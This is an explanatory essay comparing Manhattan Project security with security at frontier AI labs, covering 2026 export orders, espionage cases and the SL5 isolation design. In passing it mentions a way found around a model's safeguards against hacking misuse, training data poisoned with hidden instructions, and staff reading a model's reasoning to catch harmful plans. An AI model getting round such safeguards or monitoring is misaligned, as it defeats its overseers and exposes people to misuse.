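Government authority was not enough to produce good security at the American weapons laboratories, even by the 1990s. Officials suspected that China had obtained design information about the W88, an advanced American warhead, and they suspected a scientist at Los Alamos. In March 1999 President Clinton asked a panel of his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, to examine security at the laboratories. The panel published its report, *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*, that June.

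The panel admired the laboratories' science but condemned almost everything about how the Department of Energy protected it. Responsibility for security was spread across headquarters, field offices and the contractors who ran the laboratories, so it was hard to say who was at fault when something went wrong. Controls on classified computer files and checks on foreign visitors were weak. Earlier inspectors had reported many of the same problems over two decades, and the department had reorganised itself repeatedly without fixing them. Officials had also resisted a presidential directive of February 1998 to strengthen counterintelligence. The panel concluded that the department was "incapable of reforming itself".

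In 1999, a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended taking the weapons laboratories out of the Department of Energy's normal chain of command. Later that year, Congress created a semi-autonomous agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2000, Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives that held nuclear weapons data, which were later found behind a photocopier.

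The panel also thought some of the public alarm went beyond the evidence by treating possible damage as certain. That caution was wise, because the government never charged the Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, with espionage. It charged him with 59 other counts, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information.

The report is about a civilian department that left daily work to the University of California and other contractors, so its findings may not fully apply to military control, although contractors ran the wartime sites too. The department had cleared staff, armed guards, criminal law and access to intelligence, but for years its managers did not make the laboratories use them well. AI labs have the opposite problem, because their executives can change the rules quickly but many of the tools belong to the state. The "government" column in the comparison therefore describes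 what a program could do, while predicting theft also depends on how much the program actually did.

### Why a company might keep quiet

A lab that discovers a theft has reasons not to report it. Lyons, of the 2430 Group, gave the fullest account of these reasons in Senate testimony, though he was speaking as an advocate asking Congress for new laws. He said a company that reports a theft faces years of cooperation with investigators, possible retaliation in the Chinese market and awkward questions about its management. Executives watch quarterly earnings, while the harm from espionage may take years to appear.

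Lyons also told the senators that there is no requirement to report such thefts, which is slightly overstated. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. The rule covers Google and, since its share listing in November 2026, Anthropic. But the company decides what is material, and the rule concerns break-ins to information systems, so it probably would not cover a researcher who memorized a method and left with it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury.

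Company accounts are no better as a source. Lyons blamed the US accounting standard ASC 450-20, which requires a company to record a loss that is probable and that it can estimate. It is hard to estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a competitor in five years, so the loss goes unrecorded. The standard is somewhat stricter than he described, since a company must also disclose a loss that is reasonably possible. A simpler reason thefts don't appear is that American companies mostly expense research in the year they pay for it, so a training method developed in-house has little or no value on the balance sheet to write off.

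Prosecutions are few. Lyons put them at ten to twenty a year under the Economic Espionage Act, "against the thousands of incidents occurring". Anyone can check the first figure against court records, but he gave no source for the second, and unreported thefts are hard to count. His claim that penalties are small compared with the losses has better support. The chipmaker Micron estimated its losses from one theft at up to $8.75 billion, and the criminal fine was $60 million.

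Lyons's claim that the victim "receives nothing from the prosecution" is wrong in at least one of his examples. He told the committee that Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, was fined $59 million for stealing software from the Massachusetts firm American Superconductor. The fine was $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay most of the $59 million to American Superconductor. Lyons's broader point about weak remedies still holds, because American Superconductor had lost over a billion dollars in market value.

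Weapons programs also hide their losses, and the officers who wrote the Manhattan Project's official history did not know how much it had lost. But a government contractor that holds classified information must report suspected spying and breaches to the government. Officials who see reports from many contractors can notice a campaign that no single company would recognise. Companies have no such duty for most AI secrets, which is one more reason to doubt that the short list of known thefts from labs is complete.

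### Requests and offers of help from Washington in 2026

In 2026 Congress and the White House tried to fill some of these gaps, mostly through voluntary requests. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, the last two of which are start-ups. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, announced the letters in *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. The senators asked how each company detects Chinese espionage, manages insiders, secures sensitive information about its models and notifies the government of a threat. The letters do not compel an answer, and none of the nine companies seems to have published one.

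The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went further. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Section 4(c) gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence community and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". Besides help with vetting, the partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly attackers test a lab's defences, research that companies cannot do alone, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. The section also mentions protection against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

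This list matches the labs' weaknesses well, especially on intelligence. But "willing" lets a lab decline, and "may include" lets an agency offer very little. The section provides no dedicated funding and sets no minimum security standard. The NSA can only offer a lab advice, whereas Groves could tell DuPont what to do at Hanford.

The 120 days ran out on 3 October. There is little public evidence of what followed. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, the retired general H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Trump, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) noted that recent executive orders on quantum computing had given the FBI and intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum research, and that AI had no equivalent framework. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia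 spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators said in November they were helping companies guard against spies, but that some executives called the help one-sided.

The clearest sign of progress came on 8 December, when the NSA confirmed that it was working with AI labs on defence. It said foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not name the labs or describe the help. The work probably results at least partly from NSPM-11, which gave the NSA's AI Security Center a leading role in section 4(c).

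The statement also responded to an Axios report from two days earlier that the Trump administration had asked labs to pause some mathematical research (reposted on LessWrong by interstice, 2026, as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on problems that could help someone break encryption, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. According to Axios, it was unclear whether all the labs had paused. The NSA denied that it was slowing down advances in technology, but DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

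If Axios is right, the government thought a line of research was dangerous enough to stop and valuable enough for a rival to steal, but it still had to ask for a halt. In a weapons program, the same research would have been secret from the start, and the program's director could have ended it with a written order.

### Deemed exports and the order of 12 June

The deemed export rule gives the government one strong power over who inside a private lab may see what. Under the rule, a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with its own foreign staff, whether through documents, source code or spoken explanation. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status, nor does it cover published information.

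Just Security explains that each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. Until they decide, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. There are some exceptions for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable ones for citizens of China. Companies in other industries use a "technology control plan", which consists of written rules on who may see what, backed by screening, training and physical barriers. Just Security recommends that AI labs do the same and also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that is not in any file.

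For years this mattered little to people who only used AI models at work, because the models were not controlled. Then, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

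Anthropic believed the government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The order was therefore not mainly a response to spying on the lab, but for foreign staff it had much the same effect as suddenly losing a clearance. Some of them had presumably helped build or test the models they could no longer use.

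Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how the Commerce Department withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the rest of the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, saying that companies no longer needed a licence for either model, "including deemed export". Foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for about two and a half.

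The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case of the department treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the order lasted less than three weeks, the courts may never rule on that question.

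Commerce sent the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction needs a licence. Officials often use such letters for chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented and noted that the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. The June order would have been a poor defence against spies. It treated a British engineer and a Chinese one alike and left every American employee's access untouched, whereas the Manhattan Project's security officers assessed people individually. But it does show that the government can take control of access to a private lab's models within hours, so the gap in authority between weapons programs and private labs narrows in an emergency.

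### The labs' counterintelligence staff

Labs have meanwhile been hiring people who used to hold state powers. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip company Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) takes these numbers from data that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking firm. The counts cover new hires rather than total staff, and former spies may be harder to find in such data than most workers.

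Some of the new staff monitor their colleagues. Constantin says Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence fill "internal risk" roles. The company warned in its share prospectus that states could pressure employees after they join. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

AI labs may have more counterintelligence staff per employee than the Manhattan Project did. The project had several hundred for a workforce that peaked at 130,000, while a lab might have a few dozen for several thousand employees. But a former FBI agent who works for a lab no longer has the legal powers she had at the bureau. She cannot get a warrant, demand someone's bank records, arrest anyone or search the classified files she used to read. If she breaks into a foreign hacker's server to see what he took, she commits a crime. Lying to the FBI can bring up to five years in prison, but that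 penalty did not apply when Linwei Ding signed a false statement for Google's investigator.

A lab's staff can notice a security problem, but they need the state to pursue it. In autumn 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Any lab can search a room for microphones, but finding out whom a suspect has talked to on his own phone generally requires a court order.

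Company investigators also have trouble when the person at risk is the boss. Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China has denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think that secrets were compromised. Ma reports in Fortune that intelligence officials had raised alarms about the relationship while Huang still had access to the president. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told the magazine that companies should give others a way to intervene when an executive will not listen. Pash faced a similar difficulty with Groves, although Groves himself was not under suspicion.

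### Giving labs facility clearances

One way to give company staff more of the powers they lack is to bring the labs into the system for defence contractors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that labs would eventually need government clearances for their researchers and offices built to the standard for classified work. The existing legal route is a facility clearance, the government's decision that a company may hold classified information. A federal agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company. Officials then clear its senior managers and investigate any foreign owners, and the company appoints a security officer and accepts inspections.

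This would help most with threat intelligence, because an agency could brief a lab's security team on a specific operation instead of sending a vague warning. It would also require labs to report suspicious contacts and breaches, which would weaken the incentive to keep quiet about them. Parts of some AI companies already do classified work for the government, so the arrangement would not be entirely new.

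A facility clearance would do much less for the lab's own secrets, because it protects information that the government has classified, and a lab's weights and training methods are not classified. The engineers who work on them would need clearances only if the government classified them. The labs would then face a severe staffing problem, since only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. Clearing only a small security team seems more sensible, though that team would know things about the threat that it could not explain to the researchers it was protecting. Foreign ownership could also be an obstacle to a facility clearance, because several leading labs have taken money from Gulf state funds.

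A clearance would also make a lab more dependent on the government's goodwill. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies on military use of AI. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the possible grounds. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore lose its sponsor and its intelligence briefings while foreign intelligence services were still trying to steal from it.

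## Places: isolated sites, offices and cloud computing

How easily a spy can reach a secret depends partly on where it is kept. Calling a weapons site "isolated" can mean several things. Distance and guards keep outsiders away from the staff and equipment. Network separation keeps data from passing between protected computers and the outside, and is called an air gap when there is no connection at all. Compartmentation limits each insider to the part of the secret that their work requires. A site can have one of these without the others. For example, a data centre in rural Texas can have a fast internet connection, and scientists at a fenced site can tell each other everything.

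### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

Los Alamos stood on a mesa in northern New Mexico, about 35 miles by road from Santa Fe, behind fences patrolled by military police. Its residents shared one mailing address, a post office box in Santa Fe. Oak Ridge covered about 90 square miles of Tennessee and had guarded gates on the roads in. Its town grew to 75,000 people by 1945. The Army put the main plants in separate valleys, several miles apart, so an accident at one would not wreck the others.

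Other parts of the Manhattan Project were in the middle of cities. Physicists built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. The Dayton operation, where George Koval worked, processed polonium in a converted playhouse in a residential suburb.

The remoteness of Los Alamos delayed Soviet espionage but did not prevent it. When Klaus Fuchs moved there from New York in August 1944, his courier, Harry Gold, lost track of him for about six months, until Fuchs visited his sister in Massachusetts the following February. In June 1945 Fuchs drove to Santa Fe and gave Gold papers on the plutonium bomb. Gold then went to Albuquerque and collected sketches from David Greenglass. Six months was a useful delay in a three-year project, but the Soviet Union still had the design before the Americans tested it.

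The Army controlled mail and telephones in the 1940s, when there were no computer networks to isolate. Los Alamos residents handed in their letters unsealed, and censors sent back any that named colleagues or broke other rules. These controls probably prevented much careless talk, but they did little against the known spies, who passed secrets to couriers in person.

General Leslie Groves called compartmentation "the very heart of security", and Oak Ridge came close to what he wanted. Young women at one of the uranium plants adjusted dials for months without knowing that they were separating uranium. But some jobs, including Koval's in radiation safety, spanned several compartments. Ignorance could also be dangerous. Staff who processed enriched uranium did not know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction, so Los Alamos had to send the physicist Richard Feynman to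 explain the danger.

At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists heard about problems from across the laboratory, including ones unrelated to their own work. He thought that scientists who understood the whole problem would solve it faster. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue. Only staff with scientific training could attend, which excluded machinists like Greenglass. Events in the summer of 1944 gave Oppenheimer's view some support. The laboratory found that its first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and within weeks he had moved much of the staff onto the implosion design. That would presumably have taken longer if few of them had heard of implosion.

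The Los Alamos colloquium must have widened what a spy could learn, though it was probably not decisive. Fuchs and Theodore Hall both worked on implosion, so their jobs required them to know the secret they gave away. Compartmentation limits how much each spy can take, but it is least effective against people at the centre of the work.

### Closed cities and Natanz

The Soviet Union isolated its bomb designers far more thoroughly. In 1946 it set up its first weapons laboratory at Sarov, a former monastery town about 230 miles east of Moscow. It took the town off its maps and later called it Arzamas-16, after a different town. Troops guarded the perimeter, and until the mid-1950s most staff could not leave even for a holiday. Other closed cities produced plutonium and enriched uranium under similar rules.

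Historians know of no Western agent inside the Sarov laboratory in those years. The United States learned of the first Soviet test from radioactive dust that one of its aircraft collected. This is good evidence that extreme isolation can work, but isolation was not the only reason, because Western services struggled to run agents anywhere in Stalin's Soviet Union. A later case suggests that isolation did add protection. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a military radar institute in Moscow, spied for the CIA from 1979 to 1985. He took secret papers home and photographed them there. Tolkachev worked for the same state as the scientists in Sarov, under much the same secrecy laws, but he lived in an ordinary city where American officers could meet him.

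No AI lab could hire people on Sarov's terms, since its engineers would leave for a competitor. A lab can isolate its computers much more easily than its staff, and the best-known test of such isolation came at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Natanz had guards, buried halls and control computers with no internet connection. Malicious software called Stuxnet still reached those computers and is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and former officials attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it.

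Stuxnet, a sabotage operation, showed that a capable state can get code into an isolated network. A thief also needs to get data out, and insiders have done that. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and carried them off the base. An air gap still prevents the easiest kind of attack, in which hackers try again and again over the internet from their own country. Attackers must instead get a person or a device inside the building, and few can do that often.

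### Where the labs keep their people and machines

Los Alamos kept the people who knew the secret on an isolated mesa, while frontier labs keep their researchers in San Francisco, London and other big cities. The labs put many of their machines in remote places, where land and electricity are cheaper, and the researchers reach them over a network. Thiergart (2025), the leader of the group behind the SL5 draft, said in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected labs to end this practice.

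Most of the computers the labs use belong to other companies. The table shows the main arrangements that the labs and their suppliers had announced by the end of 2025. Labs sign such contracts every few months, so a full list for late 2026 would probably be longer.

| Lab | Main machines | Who owns or runs them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A very large site at Abilene, Texas, and several cloud contracts | Crusoe built Abilene and Oracle runs the computers; Microsoft, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google supply more |
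| Anthropic | An Amazon complex in Indiana, Google's AI chips, Microsoft's cloud | Amazon, Google and Microsoft; Fluidstack is building further sites in Texas and New York |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own AI chips | Mostly Google |

Some of the machines are abroad. The Emirati company G42 is building a data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate, with the first part planned for 2026. Amazon offers Anthropic's models from data centres in countries such as Germany and Japan. A data centre needs a model's weights to run it, so copies of the weights must exist in several countries, though the labs do not publish where. Since 2025, Google has also offered its Gemini models on hardware in customers' own buildings, including buildings with no internet connection.

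Many people who do not work for the lab can therefore get close to the hardware. The cloud company's technicians replace failed chips, its administrators manage the servers remotely, and chip makers send engineers to fix faults. Guards, electricians and cooling contractors often work for the landlord. The host country's government can also demand entry.

Someone who gets near a server may still be unable to read what is on it, because storage is normally encrypted. Amazon says its server design also gives its own staff no way to log in and read a customer's memory. The weights are more vulnerable while the model is running, because a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and hides it from whoever runs the machine, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers do not promise it will withstand a physical attack on the hardware.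 They also say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, so an attacker who defeats that processor may gain more access than he should have.

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for work on AI security, and tamper-proof hardware for holding weights eighth. Labs probably did not already have good versions of both, or the experts would have ranked them lower.

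Relying on a cloud provider can make a lab more secure, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have much larger security teams than a start-up could afford and have defended themselves against state hackers for many years. But they also make serious mistakes. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of senior US officials, and a government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. Governments also depend on these providers. Until ProPublica reported the practice in July 2025, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon, supervised by American escorts who often lacked the skill to check their work.

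### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Offices give spies another place to collect information. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had installed it, wrapped in toilet paper, about two days earlier, and that its contents were encrypted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives these details and announces a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The case has not gone to trial, and the prosecutors' account of what he did remains an allegation.

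Prosecutors say that security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it. On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the recorder, he allegedly came back and looked behind the television. The complaint also says that security staff found a similar recorder and his identity card in a bag he left in another room that day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

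Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. The evidence of spying for a state is disputed. Prosecutors point to his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) adds that a Saudi military official allegedly paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the country after the arrest. The defence replied in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors said their investigation was continuing.

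Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay any bail the court set. On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked to revoke the release the next day, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a court would hear the request on 3 December.

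OpenAI said soon after the arrest that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. But people used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. A recorder there could have captured the lab's plans and some of its methods, however tightly the lab limited network traffic.

The company apparently found the recorder within two days, but it may have missed earlier recordings. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says investigators later found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and subject.

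Government buildings have had the same problem. In 1999 the FBI caught a Russian intelligence officer outside the State Department in Washington, picking up signals from a transmitter hidden in the woodwork of a conference room. The US government has stricter rules for rooms approved for its most sensitive intelligence. Staff leave phones and most other electronics outside, and the walls have to block sound. An engineer could still smuggle a recorder into such a room, but would find it harder to leave one behind an uninspected television.

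### Who could read what inside OpenAI

The arrest did not surprise some former employees. Citing five people, Reuters reported in November 2026 that staff had complained about security to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Some of the staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

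They complained mainly about compartmentation. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one did not contain model weights or critical details of its models. One of the five agreed that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

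A shared repository has much the same purpose as Oppenheimer's colloquium, which was to help people work faster by letting them see what others had done. But it exposes more, because an engineer who opens it has the exact text, rather than only what a physicist could remember from a colloquium. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

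OpenAI seems to be taking the problem more seriously. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is a big commitment for a company competing with other labs. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote of AI leaders in general that competition was so tense that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

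### The SL5 design

The draft SL5 Standard describes how a lab could isolate its most dangerous models without moving all its staff to a remote site. The lab would develop, train and internally use these models on a protected network with no connection to the internet or to its ordinary computers. The network may join several buildings, including offices in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

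This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single building. Every program has to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run there. A lab may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly.

A hardware device limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Large transfers have to go on encrypted drives that people carry under guard. The limit works even if nobody detects the thief, because it does not depend on recognising stolen data.

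The time needed to transfer a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. A 2-terabyte file of weights, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, would take about 4.4 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. Smaller files take proportionally less time, so below some size a limit on speed stops helping.

| What a thief sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
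|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of the size | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| 10,000 pages of plain text, about 30 megabytes | A quarter of a second | 4 minutes |
| A few lines of code, about 1 kilobyte | Almost instant | Less than a hundredth of a second |

At the slower speed, a thief would have to use the whole connection for half a year, and by then the lab might have replaced the model. Someone would also probably notice that the connection was full. Compression weakens this defense, since a thief may accept a slightly worse copy of the model to get it in six weeks, but a lab can respond by lowering the limit.

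The limit barely protects algorithmic secrets. The 10,000 pages that Soviet intelligence collected from the Manhattan Project could leave an enclave as plain text in four minutes, and Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that an algorithmic secret could be just a couple of lines of code. The SL5 draft therefore has to rely on the air gap around the wider network, guarded rooms and staff vetting to protect such secrets. It selects its building rules from the US government's standard for intelligence facilities. How many of these rules a lab needs depends on whether it is guarding only against the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage and the theft of methods.

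The draft acknowledges that encrypted lines between cities may not withstand a top state attacker. Isolated networks still have to let some things in, as Natanz showed. Labs, for example, need outside data for training, which could carry hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt a model. The design would hold such data in a separate area for automatic checks and human review, but the draft says the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

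### What the design would cost

Researchers would no longer have an internet connection on the same machine as their code, so they could not download a software library or let an AI agent search the web from inside the protected network. Anyone who studies the numbers inside a model would have to work in an enclave, where even a small change to a program needs testing and a signature.

The limit on outgoing data creates a problem for safety research. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Safety staff read that reasoning to check whether the model is planning something it should not. They would have to read it inside the enclave or see only the answers.

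At 1 megabit per second, an enclave could send out about 11 gigabytes a day, or billions of words of text, minus whatever the lab reserves for other uses. That is probably enough for a research group but far too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart herself asked in 2025 whether a lab at SL5 could keep running models for outside users. The draft is written mainly for a lab whose AI systems do most of its research, and whose best models are therefore worth more to it used internally than sold.

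The limit would most hinder training that is split across several sites. Each data centre repeatedly calculates corrections to the model and sends them to the others. A full set of corrections can be about as large as the model itself, so one 2-terabyte exchange would take another 185 days under the limit. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that guarded couriers could carry drives between sites once a day. That would move data about 185 times faster than the capped connection, but ordinary training methods exchange corrections far more often than once a day.

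Labs have been moving towards training across several sites, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft linked large new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to use them for the same training run. A lab that adopted the draft as written would need one enormous site or a new way to train.

Thiergart said that the strict compartmentation usual in secret government programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies, though she did not put a number on the loss. She also said that engineers did not want to move to remote sites. A middle course may be possible, since Los Alamos strictly controlled who entered but allowed fairly open discussion inside. However, that openness helped Fuchs and Hall get the information they passed to the Soviet Union.

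Buildings and chips take years to design, so a lab cannot wait for a crisis before starting. The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. But it expects that on the current path labs will automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to its own description of its work, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

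### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos now guards the weights of an AI model as well as bomb designs. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Scientists from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories would share it.

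In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The delivery resembled what the SL5 draft would later require. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August o3 was running on the Venado supercomputer on a classified network, for work that included studying how plutonium ages. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) says that the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data.

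The installation shows that people can use a frontier model productively without an internet connection. The scientists wanted to use it immediately, and one Los Alamos official told Vox he was surprised by how quickly they came to depend on it. The installation is weaker evidence about whether a lab could build models offline, because Los Alamos received o3 as a finished file and only had to run it. It did not have to train the model, improve it every few months or hire people who could.

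The guards and the classified network at Los Alamos did little to protect o3 itself, because OpenAI was selling access to the same model and also had copies in commercial data centres. A file that exists in several places is about as exposed as its least protected copy, so a spy would have had little reason to try the one at Los Alamos. The precautions mainly protected the nuclear data that scientists gave the model. They would do more to protect the model itself if a weapons laboratory trained it further on classified data, because the new weights might then exist only on the classified network.

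## Use: secret weapons and products on sale

Commercial deployment means letting people outside the lab use a model, usually for payment. They reach it through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. They do not receive the model's weights, so OpenAI could sell access to o3 to the public and still send a copy of the weights to Los Alamos under armed guard.

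Deploying a model affects secrecy in three ways. Outsiders can ask the model as many questions as they can pay for. The lab has to copy the weights to many more machines, often in a cloud provider's data centres. Competitors also learn from each release what is possible. A secret weapons program avoids the first two effects, but others still learn what is possible once it uses its weapon.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

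By 1940 physicists in several countries knew that neutrons could split uranium and that this might set off an explosive chain reaction. They did not know whether anyone could build a practical bomb this way. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that it was possible, and Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the bomb, later called this "the great disclosure".

Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published Smyth's official account of the project, known as the Smyth Report. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that advocates of maximum openness and of maximum secrecy had both supported publication. General Leslie Groves and others on the secrecy side expected so many people to be tempted to talk that only an official account could show them where to stop. Von Hippel's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* similarly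 describes the report as marking a public boundary between what project staff could discuss and what could send them to prison.

Under their written rules, the reviewers could approve a fact if it helped people understand the project and competent scientists already knew it or could guess it. They could also approve a fact that about 15 scientists could discover in a good college laboratory within a year.

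| The report disclosed | The report withheld |
|---|---|
| The basic physics of chain reactions | The critical masses of uranium and plutonium, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction |
| Which ways of enriching uranium and making plutonium had worked, in outline | The nature of the barriers that separated uranium at Oak Ridge |
| That one piece of bomb material could be fired into another, as in a gun | Implosion, and the impurity in plutonium that ruled out the gun method |
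| How the project was organised | Most numerical values |

Smyth gave the barriers as an example of what he had withheld. Fourmilab (2019) lists the omissions about bomb design and notes that the word "implosion" does not appear in the text. The missing numbers come from a letter from Smyth to Los Alamos, quoted in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012).

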